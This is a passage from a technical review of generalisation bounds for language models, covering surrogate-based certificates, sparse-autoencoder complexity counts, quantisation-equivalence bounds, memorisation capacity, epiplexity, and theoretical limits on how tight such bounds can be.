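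*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) examined this trade-off by searching for the tightest bounds PAC-Bayes could give in principle on small artificial classification problems. These bounds were competitive with one common test-set bound but looser than Langford's. For neural networks, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) still describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds as significantly weaker than estimates from a test set.

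Better mathematics probably won't close the gap. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) calls the Occam bound the tightest of the bounds that reuse the training data, and cites Langford's proof that nobody can improve it without extra information. The reason to compute a compression bound is therefore its link to a property of the model. Three proposals from 2026 try to establish that link for models that people use, without first compressing them into worse models.

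### A surrogate that mostly agrees with the model

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify a classifier f through a simpler surrogate h that already has a good bound. If f is wrong on an example and h is right, the two must disagree on it. So

> error of f ≤ error of h + probability that f and h disagree

Measuring the disagreement requires fresh examples but no labels, since it only compares two predictions. Langford's method then turns the measured rate into an upper limit on the true rate. The guarantee applies to f without rounding or retraining, however complex f is. Every term on the right-hand side is either measured or proved, under the usual assumption that the examples are independent.

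The researchers tried several kinds of surrogate for a convolutional network on MNIST and a larger one, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10. The bounds on the original network's error hold with 99% probability:

| Source of the surrogate's guarantee | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on a random subset, tested on the rest | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Short description (SubLoRA) | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Trained on a few selected examples (Pick-To-Learn) | 3.90% | 57.13% |
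| PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Measured test error of the original network | 0.50% | 5.84% |

Earlier bounds for unmodified networks are far worse. A bound that divides up the input space gives 87% and 91%, and one based on weight size gives more than 300 million per cent on MNIST.

When the surrogate is much worse than the original network, the method counts some of its mistakes twice, once in the surrogate's own bound and again in the disagreement term. On CIFAR-10, the SubLoRA surrogate has a test error of about 15% and a bound of 20.15%. The disagreement term adds another 14.9 points, although the original network is right in many of these disagreements.

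The short descriptions are also less impressive than they look. The CIFAR-10 surrogate's description is only 0.03 KB because the researchers first trained the surrogate on half of the training images and counted only the later changes. Those changes improved it little, if at all, so the bound is close to a held-out test of the pretrained network, as with the data-dependent priors for image classifiers. The best surrogate in the table has an explicitly test-based guarantee.

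The disagreement set for CIFAR-10 consisted of about 9,000 images whose labels the researchers had but did not use. Testing the original network directly on these labelled images would have given an even tighter bound of about 6.4%, assuming the same error of 5.84%. The disagreement method is useful when labels are expensive, and Bazinet and colleagues found that one or two thousand unlabelled images were enough for a tight disagreement term on MNIST.

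They also applied it to GPT-2 and the smaller DistilBERT, both fine-tuned to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. The surrogates were frozen pretrained models with adapters of about 2 KB, trained partly to imitate the originals. Because the researchers chose each surrogate using the unlabelled reviews, its description length enters the bound twice. For both models, the bound on the error rate is below the 50% expected from random guessing. For a second loss, the Huber loss, which can't exceed 0.18, the bounds are 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2. A classifier that always gives both labels a probability of one half has a Huber loss of 0.08, so only the DistilBERT bound is non-vacuous by the standard of random guessing.

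Bazinet and colleagues suggest extending the method to text generation with the token-level bound. The method's main attraction is that it needs no labels, but this is no advantage for text, where the correct answer at each position is the next token. Anyone with fresh documents on which to compare two language models can directly measure the loss of the one they care about. The label-free version of the theorem is also useless for the loss in bits, because it multiplies the disagreement by a factor of order V/α, or about 500,000 for GPT-2 with α = 0.1.

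Comparing a model with its quantised copy is a more promising use and needs no compression bound. For the review classifiers, the four-bit versions obtained this way have error rates provably within about two percentage points of the originals'.

### Counting active features

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* measures complexity inside the model using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network trained to express the language model's activations at one layer as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers use these features to interpret models because many respond to a recognisable topic or kind of word. For GPT-2, the dictionary has m = 24,576 features, and the autoencoder uses 64 at a time.

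The method first runs the model on calibration text and collects the P features that occur at least once. It then treats the choice of this pool as the only thing that was learned. The number of possible pools of size P is the binomial coefficient "m choose P", whose logarithm is at most P log(em/P). A union bound over the pools gives, for N sequences and a largest possible loss B,

> R(model) ≤ R̂(restricted model) + ε̂ + ηB + B √[ (P log(em/P) + log 2/δ) / 2N ] + B √[ (log 4/δ) / 2N ]

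The restricted model is the language model with its activations replaced by the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, which uses only features in the pool. ε̂ is the average change in loss from inserting the autoencoder, and η is the probability that an input needs a feature outside the pool. The guarantee applies to the original network with smoothed predictions. The smoothing is heavy, since α = 0.5 gives a uniform guess half the weight in every prediction.

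These are the terms for 70,000 held-out sequences of 32 tokens from C4, a public collection of web text, in bits per token:

| Term | GPT-2 (124M) | Gemma-2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of the restricted model | 7.35 | 6.39 |
| Change from inserting the autoencoder | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Features outside the pool | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Complexity term | 6.96 | 6.49 |
| Bound, including the small last margin | 14.86 | 13.60 |
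| Random guessing | 15.62 | 17.97 |

The theorem assumes η is known, but the paper substitutes the rate it measured and ignores the sampling error. Accounting for this error would add about 0.1 bits, so both bounds would remain non-vacuous. The measured rate depends heavily on calibration. With 1,000 calibration sequences instead of 6,250, GPT-2's rate was 33% and its bound rose to 20.11 bits.

The complexity term is a bigger problem. GPT-2's pool contains 24,390 of the 24,576 features, so choosing it amounts to choosing the 186 to leave out. The logarithm of the number of ways to do that is about 1,090, but the approximation P log(em/P) gives about 24,600. With the exact count, the complexity term would drop from 6.96 to about 1.5 bits and the bound to about 9.4. If the pool included the whole dictionary, there would be only one possible pool and the logarithm would be zero, yet the approximation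 would still give 24,576. So most of the reported complexity comes from a loose inequality and has nothing to do with what GPT-2 learned.

The complexity term also barely depends on the data. In the paper, it was 6.95 bits for GPT-2 on random tokens and 6.96 bits on English. The total rose to 25.23 bits on random tokens because the model predicts them badly, which any test would have shown.

All of this uses held-out text and a frozen model, so the simple held-out bound also applies, and would give roughly 7.5 bits for GPT-2 with the same smoothing. The paper concedes that the plain Hoeffding bound is tighter. It defends its own bound as a structural explanation of why the model generalises, but that defence would need a complexity term that tracks structure.

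The paper also reports that the larger model is easier to certify. Gemma-2B's bound became non-vacuous at about 28,000 sequences and GPT-2's at about 55,000. The paper attributes this to larger models having more compressible internal dictionaries. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) used the exact count of pools and found the opposite order. All three of its models reached non-vacuous bounds, but GPT-2 needed the fewest samples and Llama-3-8B the most. The earlier ordering may therefore reflect the particular autoencoders and the formula more than model size.

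### Counting equivalent implementations

To save memory and time, engineers who quantise a model often round its activations and the cache of intermediate results it reuses while generating text, as well as its weights. This rounding can remove the effect of small differences between weights, so that many different weight files produce the same outputs. A bound based on the size of one file therefore counts details that have no effect on the outputs.

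Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, add up the prior weights of all the implementations that have the same loss on every input. An implementation here means the weights together with all the rounding rules. The complexity of a behaviour g is then

> K(g) = −log of the total prior weight of all implementations with behaviour g

For example, suppose there are three equally likely implementations and two of them behave identically. Specifying one of those two takes log₂ 3 bits, but specifying their shared behaviour takes only log₂(3/2) bits, which saves one bit. K(g) replaces log 1/P(h) in a slightly tighter version of the description-length bound. Any verified subset of the equivalent implementations gives a valid saving, so it isn't necessary to find them all.

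In the experiments on complete models, the saving comes from the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the model's input. The model adds a position code to each token's embedding and rounds the sum before the first layer, so each embedding number can take several values without changing the rounded result at any position. Multiplying the counts of these values across all the embedding numbers gives the size of a large family of models with provably identical outputs.

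The complete models are tiny. Six of them, with 9,472 parameters each, learned an artificial task, copying one of eight random symbols. Their bounds are 0.60 to 0.66 bits per symbol, compared with 4 bits for guessing among the 16 possible symbols. Another six, with 11,072 parameters each, predict the next character of Shakespeare. Their bounds are 5.04 to 5.36 bits per character, compared with 6.02 for guessing and measured losses of 3.3 to 3.6. Ordinary compression was enough to make all of these bounds non-vacuous. Counting equivalent implementations then improved them by 2% to 5% on the artificial task and by about 1% on Shakespeare.

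These guarantees cover the complete deployed model, including its rounding rules and smoothed predictions, and they require no assumptions about unmeasured quantities. But the "population" for the Shakespeare models is the set of all 1,115,362 positions in one fixed text, from which Eamaz and Soltanalian drew a million with replacement. Running the model on every position would have given the exact risk for about as much work as evaluating the full sample. Eamaz and Soltanalian state that the bound doesn't apply to any other text.

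For GPT-2 they quantised only two weight matrices in the last layer and used a simpler loss, the share of positions where the model fails to rank the true next token above one fixed alternative. Counting the full content of the two matrices gives a bound of 1, the largest possible value. The non-vacuous bounds of about 0.07 come from a much smaller prior, which covers only the reference model and versions with a single changed weight. This treats the rest of GPT-2 as fixed in advance. The saving of 14 to 15 bits is negligible compared with the millions of bits in the matrices.

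The results for larger models instead concern how many weights can change without affecting the output. In OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, Eamaz and Soltanalian identified 27,550 weights in the output layer whose signs can flip in any combination. Using 8,192 fresh stretches of text, they showed that the probability of any such combination changing a required prediction is at most 0.22% or 0.26%, depending on how the cache is rounded. They also showed that any of these edits adds at most 0.0233 nats per token to the clipped loss. This limits only the increase in loss, but combining it with a held-out bound on the same clipped loss for the unedited model would bound the loss of all 2^27,550 edited versions.

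## Experiments that separate learned patterns from memorised text

A non-vacuous bound puts an upper limit on a model's loss but doesn't show how the model achieved that loss. The model may have learned grammar, or only which words are common, or it may have stored passages. Researchers have tried to tell these possibilities apart by shuffling the text, restricting the context, rounding the weights and repeating the data. They have also measured how much random text a network can store.

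### Shuffled text

In their first paper on language models, Lotfi and colleagues randomly shuffled the tokens within each sequence, then trained models and computed bounds on the shuffled text. Shuffling destroys grammar and phrases, but the earlier tokens in a sequence still reveal its topic. After "referee", "goal" and "penalty", "match" is more likely than "enzyme".

Shuffling the word order made the bounds worse, so the original bounds depended partly on word order. The bound on top-1 error, which was 96.41% for normal text, became vacuous, while the bounds on top-100 error and bits per token stayed non-vacuous. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that shuffling makes it extremely hard to predict the exact next token, but less hard to pick tokens that fit the general context.

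A non-vacuous bound in bits per token is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything about word order. The vacuous top-1 bound is less informative, because it partly reflects the length of the models' descriptions. Always guessing "the" works as well on shuffled text as on normal text, and this rule takes almost no bits to describe, so its top-1 error bound would be about 97%. The SubLoRA description and the subsampling add roughly eight percentage points, which is more than the share of tokens the rule gets right and would make even this rule's bound vacuous.

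### Tables of counts

The token-level bound of 7.61 bits for the quantised GPT-2 could also reflect nothing more than simple statistics. To check this, Lotfi and colleagues computed the same kind of bound for Markov chains in their follow-up paper. A Markov chain of order k is a table that lists, for every run of k tokens in its training text, how often each token came next. With k = 0, it is just a list of token frequencies. They also trained and quantised versions of GPT-2 that could see only the last k tokens. These are the bounds on OpenWebText in bits per token, where random guessing gives 15.62:

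| Visible tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Markov chain | 11.3 | 10.5 | 15.3 | 22.4 | – |
| GPT-2, quantised | 13.9 | 11.1 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 |

The list of token frequencies has a bound 4.3 bits below the threshold, even though it makes the same prediction at every position. So whether a bound is non-vacuous matters much less than how low it is. The token-level bound for the GPT-2 trained with SubLoRA was 10.49 bits, practically the same as the bound for the chain with one visible token. That bound alone can't show that the SubLoRA model learned more than which pairs of tokens are common.

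The ordinary GPT-2 passes this test. Even if the margins account for two of the 10.5 bits in the best chain's bound, the chain's loss is still well above 7.6 bits. GPT-2 must therefore use more than token frequencies and counts of adjacent pairs.

With no visible tokens, GPT-2 has a worse bound than the frequency list because its description is much longer. At two bits per weight, GPT-2's 124 million weights add about 1.8 bits to the bound. The frequency list's 50,257 counts, at 32 bits each, add about 0.15 bits.

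The results for two and four visible tokens overstate GPT-2's advantage over the chains. Lotfi and colleagues attribute the chains' poor bounds to the growing number of statistics to store, but they also trained the chains on only a million tokens, which they considered enough for performance to converge. Most runs of four tokens in the rest of OpenWebText never occur in such a small sample, so the table has no useful counts for them. Practical models based on counts fall back on shorter contexts in these cases, and such a model would probably do much better than 22.4 bits.

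Lotfi and colleagues also conclude that the bounds reflect the ability of transformer networks such as GPT-2 to capture long-range correlations. The table gives little support for this, because the first four visible tokens lower GPT-2's bound by 6.0 bits and the next 1,020 lower it by only 0.3. Most of what the bound certifies could come from patterns that span five tokens or fewer.

### Random sequences are forgotten first

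Lotfi and colleagues also tested whether patterns survive compression better than arbitrary content. They used short arithmetic expressions to generate 984 sequences of 30 integers, then made random sequences by drawing uniformly from the integers that occurred in the first set. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on each set for 1,000 passes. Then they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer allowed values and measured how accurately each model still predicted the integers in its own training sequences.

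The model trained on random sequences lost its accuracy far sooner. Lotfi and colleagues see a parallel with a 2023 finding by Jin and colleagues that smaller language models lose the ability to recall facts before they lose the ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

A likely reason for this result is that rounding errors damage separately stored items more than a rule that the network applies at many positions. A lack of space can't explain it, because the network would have 124 million bits even at one bit per weight, while the random sequences contain only about 590,000 bits at a generous 20 bits per integer.

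The experiment supports the idea that when a heavily rounded model has a low loss, it is mainly because the model has learned patterns. But it measured accuracy only on training sequences, so it doesn't show that the first model could continue a new sequence from the same kind of expression.

### Repeated passes over the same text

A model that sees the same text repeatedly has more opportunity to memorise it. Qiu and colleagues trained a model for multiple passes over 100 million tokens and tracked its requential code, the description that records how a teacher selected the model's training text. The training loss fell throughout, but the complexity penalty soon rose by more than the loss fell, so the bound was best after about one pass.

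During the first pass, the sample grows along with the description. After that, the sample stays at 100 million tokens while the description gets longer, so the bits per token rise. Qiu and colleagues interpret this as a prediction that the model will gradually overfit as it memorises its training data. This prediction couldn't be derived from a bound based on a file of weights, because the file is about the same size after every pass.

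The prediction is partly built into the method, though, because the requential code can only grow during training. The penalty would therefore rise on repeated data whether or not the model was memorising passages. The timing also looks too early, since validation loss in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* kept improving until the sixteenth pass, though with a different model and corpus.

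### Epiplexity

Researchers can also use the requential code to compare how much there is to learn in different kinds of data. Qiu and colleagues trained models on five billion tokens each of random strings, trivially repeating strings, images and text, using a single pass so that the models wouldn't memorise random content. The descriptions were short for both kinds of string, much longer for images and longest for text.

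Other codes can't produce this ranking, because prequential codes have similar lengths for random strings, images and text, and the size of a weight file mostly reflects the number of parameters.

The description length in this experiment is an estimate of epiplexity, a measure that Finzi and colleagues introduced in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. To define it, take a random source of data X and all the programs that can compute probabilities for X, and generate samples, within a time limit T. Among these, find the program P that minimises

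> length of P in bits + expected number of bits needed to encode X using P's probabilities

The length of this best program is the epiplexity of X. The second term is the time-bounded entropy of X, which measures how much of X remains unpredictable. For a string of fair coin tosses, the best program is a few bits long and assigns heads and tails equal probability, so the epiplexity is tiny and the entropy is as large as the string's length. For a string that alternates between 0 and 1, both are tiny.

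The definition leaves out memorised passages. The second term averages over everything the source might produce, so storing a passage that happens to occur in one sample lengthens P without lowering the average. However, a real network may not be the best program, so its measured description can still include memorised text.

The time limit is necessary because some data only look random. A pseudorandom generator expands a short seed into a long string, and a program with unlimited time could search for the seed and predict the rest of the string. Finzi and colleagues prove that for programs limited to polynomial time, the output of a secure generator has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity.

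They illustrate the measure with cellular automata. Each example starts with a row of 64 random cells, which are either on or off. A fixed rule then updates every cell 48 times based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so each takes eight bits to state. Language models had to predict the final row from the first:

- Rule 15 produces periodic behaviour. The models learned it quickly, and both entropy and epiplexity were low.
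- Rule 30 produces output that is too hard to predict with limited computation. The models made no progress, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was low.
- Rule 54 produces complex but partly predictable behaviour. The loss fell slowly over a long period, and epiplexity was high.

The models trained on rule 54 learned far more than the rule's eight bits. Finzi and colleagues think the models learned shapes that travel across the row and what happens when these collide, because they didn't have enough computation to apply the rule 48 times. In a related experiment, the researchers trained a model that computed the intermediate rows one after another. Above a certain amount of computation, this model did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because the model had learned the short rule. So a model can learn real patterns that are not stated in the rule that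 generated its data, and which patterns it learns depends on how much computation it can use.

Finzi and colleagues also compared three kinds of natural data, OpenWebText, chess games and small images, again with five billion tokens each. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random detail such as exact pixel values.

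Finzi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training on text transfers to so many other tasks. A chess experiment gives some direct support. They trained models on the same games in two formats, with the final board position either before or after the moves. Putting the board first made the games harder to predict and raised the epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the models trained on this format were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee transfer to any particular task, since the learned structure may be irrelevant to it. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses epiplexity to choose and generate training data.

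Higher epiplexity loosens a generalisation bound. If models reach the same training loss on two datasets of equal size, the dataset with more to learn gives the looser bound. A long model description isn't by itself evidence of learned patterns, because a network trained for many passes on random strings would also have one.

### How many bits a parameter can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation separately from patterns. They compare the trained model with a reference model that represents what anyone could learn from the source in general. For a text x, they define

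> unintended memorisation = −log₂ p_ref(x) + log₂ max( p_model(x), p_ref(x) )

The memorisation of a text x is the number of bits saved in encoding x by using the trained model as well as the reference model. If the reference model alone needs 40 bits to encode a sentence and the two models together need 25, the trained model has memorised 15 bits of it. A correct answer to an addition problem counts as memorised only if the reference model predicts it poorly.

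Morris and colleagues measured the most that a model can memorise by training small GPT-style models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of memorised bits levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

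These figures are lower limits on capacity, because a better-trained model might store more. Later measurements vary with the task and the set-up. *Local Redundancy* (2026) reports 1.7 bits per parameter for a time-series model and 1.0 for an image classifier. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained small transformers on random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that adapters on a small model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. On a network with random frozen weights, an adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, but this rose to 3.23 when the researchers added one trainable number to scale the network's outputs. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter therefore applies to GPT-style models trained in a particular way, and other networks may store much less.

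Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real text, using 64-token sequences from FineWeb with all duplicates removed. For a fixed model, the loss on new text rose as the dataset grew towards the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model without room to store each sequence separately has to share information between sequences, which leads to generalisation. The fall in loss beyond capacity fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

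They also gave the models the first 32 tokens of training sequences and checked whether they completed the rest exactly. Models trained on very small datasets completed every sequence. As the datasets grew, the completion rate fell until it was almost the same as for sequences the models had never seen. Completing a passage word for word therefore does not prove that a model stored it, since some passages are predictable. However, real corpora contain many repeated passages, which models are more likely to memorise.

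If the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for the smallest GPT-2, that model can memorise at most about 450 million bits, or about 1% of the 39 billion bits needed to store OpenWebText with GPT-2's predictions. Memorising that much could lower the average training loss over nine billion tokens by only 0.05 bits per token. This is strong evidence that GPT-2's low loss comes almost entirely from learned patterns. But the model could still have stored many particular texts, because 1% of the corpus is equivalent to about 90,000 documents of average length.

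### Capacity and description length

A model can't memorise more bits about its training text than it takes to describe the model. One that has stored 3.6 bits of random text per parameter therefore can't be compressed below 3.6 bits per parameter without losing some of that text. The requential code describes the compute-optimal models of Qiu and colleagues in roughly one bit per parameter, so those models can have memorised at most about that much. This is consistent with the capacity measurements, which give the most a network can store when it has nothing else to learn.

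Researchers chose to round the Pythia models to four bits per parameter for the quantisation bounds, so the closeness of that number to 3.6 doesn't mean that the models were full. LLaMA2 still predicts text well at two bits per weight, so most of what it needs for prediction must fit in less than 3.6 bits per parameter.

The two approaches differ much more in the gap they allow. At 20 tokens per parameter, memorising 3.6 bits per parameter can lower the average training loss by at most 0.18 bits per token. The variance-based bound for four bits per parameter allows a generalisation gap of about 3 bits per token.

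Most of this difference arises because the bound has to cover every possible use of the stored bits. For example, the filter that made GPT-2 guess at random on almost all new documents didn't lower the training loss, so the definition of Morris and colleagues would count none of the filter's bits as memorisation. Their definition measures how much storing the training text helps a model on that text, but it can't be used to bound how badly the model does on other text.

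## Does a non-vacuous bound show that a model has found patterns?

When Lotfi and colleagues published the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, they took them to indicate that these models can discover regularities which hold in unseen text. The argument has four steps:

1. The model predicts its sample better than uniform guessing does.
2. The model's description is far shorter than the information in the sample.
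3. Therefore, unless the sample was a very unlucky draw, the model also predicts fresh data from the same source better than uniform guessing does.
4. No model can do that without using regularities of the source.

The first step is a measurement. Its only uncertainty comes from evaluating a subsample, and the bound already allows for that.

The second step does not specify how short the description has to be. A model can compress its training text enormously and still have a description too long for the theorem to give a non-vacuous bound. In a uniform code, OpenWebText's nine billion tokens take 141 billion bits. GPT-2 at two bits per parameter takes 0.25 billion, less than 0.2% of that, and its document-level bound is still vacuous. The bound depends on the number of bits per independent example, here a document. With eight million documents and the usual smoothing (α = 0.1), even a model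 that predicted every training token perfectly could use only about two bits per document before the bound became vacuous.

The third step is the theorem, so it holds if the documents are independent and the code was fixed in advance. The step is weaker for token-level bounds, because "fresh data" then means new tokens after contexts already in the sample.

The fourth step follows from a standard identity, which Qiu and colleagues also use to analyse code lengths:

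> expected loss = entropy of the source + KL(source, model)

Uniform guessing has an expected loss of log₂ V on any source, where V is the vocabulary size. Even a perfect predictor has an expected loss equal to the source's entropy, so a model can beat uniform guessing only if the source makes some tokens more likely than others and the model's predictions are closer to the source than uniform ones are. For the heavily compressed GPT-2, the bound certifies an improvement of at least 15.62 − 12.12 = 3.5 bits per token over uniform guessing. A non-vacuous bound therefore shows that the model has found regularities, but "regularities" here means anything that makes some tokens more likely than others.

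### Three imagined models

Three imagined models show how much the argument can exclude. The first is a lookup table that stores all of OpenWebText. The second is a table of word frequencies that ignores the context and sorts GPT-2's 50,257 tokens into 16 frequency bands, at four bits per token. The third knows word frequencies and some grammar, which together take 300,000 bits and give it a loss of 9 bits per token, and it also stores 100 training documents word for word. These are their document-level bounds, in bits per token, including the margin for subsampling:

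| Model | Description length | Loss on the sample | Complexity term | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup table | 39 billion bits | 0.2 | 770 | 770 |
| Word frequencies | 0.2 million bits | 11.0 | 1.8 | 13.0 |
| Grammar and 100 stored documents | 1.3 million bits | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.7 |
| Random guessing | – | 15.6 | – | 15.6 |

(The loss of 11 bits for word frequencies is an estimate from Lotfi and colleagues' bound for a list of token frequencies.)

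A lookup table that stores only some of the documents still has a vacuous bound. If it stores 1% of them and guesses on the rest, its average loss falls by 0.15 bits, but its complexity term is 77 bits. The reduction in loss is proportional to the share of documents stored, while the complexity term grows with the square root of that share, so the complexity term is larger than the reduction at every share.

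Some memorised text helps a model predict new documents. Many websites carry the same cookie notice, and a model that has memorised it will predict it on pages it has never seen. The notice therefore counts as a pattern, defined as a regularity that improves prediction on unseen data, and the bound does not distinguish it from a rule of grammar.

The word-frequency table has a comfortably non-vacuous bound, less than one bit above the 12.12 bits of the first certified GPT-2. The table captures a real pattern, but hardly anyone who asks whether language models learn patterns has word frequencies in mind.

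The third model also has a non-vacuous bound, even though it has memorised 100 documents. It could store about 230 before its bound became vacuous. Token-level bounds allow much more memorisation. Appending over a billion tokens of OpenWebText, more than a tenth of the corpus, to the quantised GPT-2 would raise its bound from 7.61 bits, but the bound would still be below the vacuous level of 15.62.

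A non-vacuous document-level bound therefore rules out that a model only memorises, meaning that its low loss comes entirely from passages peculiar to its sample. The model may still have memorised some passages. Even the 15-kilobyte description of the first certified GPT-2 could hold about 3,600 ten-digit phone numbers, at 33 bits each. The description length limits how much text the model can have memorised in total, and this limit is often more informative than the bound itself.

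Lotfi and colleagues go further and write that their results disprove the claim that larger language models "are simply better at regurgitating their training data". That conclusion doesn't follow, because SubLoRA gave every model, large or small, a description far too short to hold much text.

The bound also doesn't identify the patterns. Finzi and colleagues describe a "conceptually useful story" in which models learn word frequencies and grammar first, then facts and idioms, and later more complex patterns. That may well be right, but a bound doesn't show how far a model has got in this sequence.

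Reasoning is even harder to detect. If one token in a thousand is a digit that completes a sum, a model that can add has a loss 3.3 bits lower on that token than a model that guesses among ten digits. This lowers its average loss by only 0.003 bits per token, and the margins in the bounds for GPT-2 and LLaMA2 are hundreds of times larger. A bound computed only on sums could certify that a model gets new sums right, but it could not show whether the model adds the way people do.

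### The certified model and the deployed one

All four steps apply to the model in the theorem, which is usually not the one people use. The first certified GPT-2 was so compressed that it produced gibberish, and Qiu and colleagues certify a student model rather than its teacher. Rounding a model's weights after ordinary training changes the model much less.

Smoothing with α = 0.1 adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss, but it changes the text the model generates. The smoothed model picks one token in ten uniformly from the whole vocabulary, so only about 12% of 20-token sentences contain no tokens picked this way, and nobody would deploy such a model. The bounds on top-k error avoid this problem, because mixing in a uniform distribution doesn't change the order in which a model ranks the tokens.

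If the deployed model predicts held-out text better than the certified model, it has almost certainly found at least as much of the structure in the source. That test result, rather than the bound, is a good reason to believe the deployed model has learned patterns.

The guarantee also covers only the average loss. Suppose 1% of a source is in Welsh, and a model has a loss of 4 bits per token on everything else but guesses uniformly on Welsh. Its average loss is 4.12 bits. The model would be useless to Welsh readers, but this would barely change the bound.

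### New kinds of text

The theorem bounds the loss on new text from the same source as the sample, as that source was when the sample was drawn. Suppose we added a rule to the first certified GPT-2 that makes it guess uniformly on any page with a copyright notice for 2031 or later. A hundred bits should be enough to state the rule. OpenWebText has practically no such pages, so the loss on the sample would stay the same, and the extra bits would raise the bound by less than 0.001 bits per token. The bound would still be correct, because the source had practically no such pages either, but the model would be useless on the 2031 web pages that carry such a notice.

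The filter that made GPT-2 guess at random on nearly all new documents needed 80 million bits, because it had to distinguish training documents from others of the same kind. The copyright rule only has to recognise a kind of page that the source lacks, which takes very little information. Document-level bounds can detect the filter but not the copyright rule.

Training is unlikely to produce that exact rule, but it does produce short rules that later stop being true. For example, "The prime minister's surname is such-and-such" takes few bits to encode and improves predictions on news pages until the next election.

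If a future collection mixes old and new kinds of pages, the average loss can still be bounded. With α = 0.1, smoothing caps the loss at 18.9 bits per token, so the average for the first certified GPT-2 would stay below the 15.62 bits of guessing as long as pages of new kinds made up less than about half of the mixture. On the new kinds alone, the only guarantee is the 18.9-bit cap, which is worse than guessing.

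Wilson argues that neural networks and real-world data share a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity, which would explain why one architecture works for text, images and tables. This gives some reason to hope that simple models also tend to carry over to new conditions, but a short description can't be enough, because the copyright rule is very simple too.

### A classifier that generalises and memorises

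Researchers also disagree about whether even a tight bound explains why a model generalises. One of Nagarajan and Kolter's counterexamples against two-sided bounds is a simple classifier.

Each input has a few meaningful coordinates, which determine its class, and a huge number of noise coordinates. One step of gradient descent from zero produces a classifier that adds the contributions of these two groups. The meaningful coordinates always contribute 4 points towards the correct class. On a new input, the noise coordinates contribute almost nothing, because the input's noise is unrelated to the noise in the training set. On a training input, they contribute about 32 points towards the correct class, because the weights contain a copy of that input's noise. The classifier is therefore right on nearly all new inputs, and it has also memorised its training set.

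If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input, the noise contributes −32 instead of +32. This outweighs the 4, so the classifier gets all of these inputs wrong. The reversed set is exactly as probable a sample as the original. A two-sided uniform convergence bound limits the difference between sample error and true error for every typical sample paired with every classifier that training produces from such samples. It must therefore cover this classifier on the reversed sample, where the sample error is 100% and the true error is close to zero, so the bound can't be much below 1. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds fail here too.

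Setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with very few parameters, a small error and a non-vacuous bound. Nagarajan and Kolter remark that this bound "would not fully explain why the original classifier generalizes well", and they prove that in this example the bound cannot be extended to the original classifier. They conjecture that ordinary deep networks also combine a simple overall fit with many tiny fluctuations specific to the sample. Compression may have produced good bounds by removing these fluctuations.

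This objection is strong against the SubLoRA bounds but weaker against the bounds for LLaMA2, where the only compression was rounding after ordinary training. Those models may have memorised some data, but not enough to make their token-level bounds vacuous. The example does show that a model can generalise without having a short description, because memorised noise can lengthen the description without hurting predictions on new inputs.

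Nagarajan and Kolter also say that an explanatory bound should be small, apply to the unmodified network, get worse when more labels are random, and vary with network size and sample size in the same way as the true error. In 2019 they knew of no bound that did all this. Among the later language-model bounds, those for quantised GPT-2 models get worse as the models get larger, even though the models improve. The requential bounds improve with model size, but they apply only to a student model trained to obtain the bound.

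### No bound is tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that a bound that depends only on the model class, the trained model and the sample cannot be close to the true error for every training algorithm and every data source. The result applies when the model class is rich compared with the sample.

If the class can label a set of inputs in every possible way, and the sample contains half of them, the same trained model and sample can occur in two different cases. In the first, the model labels every input correctly, so its error is zero. In the second, the labels outside the sample are random, so the model still fits the sample but gets about half of the other inputs wrong, for an overall error of 25%. The bound has to give the same number in both cases, so it must be off by at least 12.5 percentage points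 in one of them. Letting the bound also depend on the training algorithm helps only partly. Gastpar and colleagues prove that, in such settings, an algorithm that learns certain families of functions well can't also have an error that is predictable across all sources.

Compression bounds are consistent with this, since they are large for nearly all models and small only for the few with short descriptions. Gastpar and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show any specific bound to be loose for a specific algorithm and source, and they acknowledge the view that it isn't important for a bound to be tight everywhere. They advise stating the sources or algorithms for which a bound should be tight. For compression bounds, these would be the sources on which training finds models with short descriptions, and nobody has an independent way to identify them.

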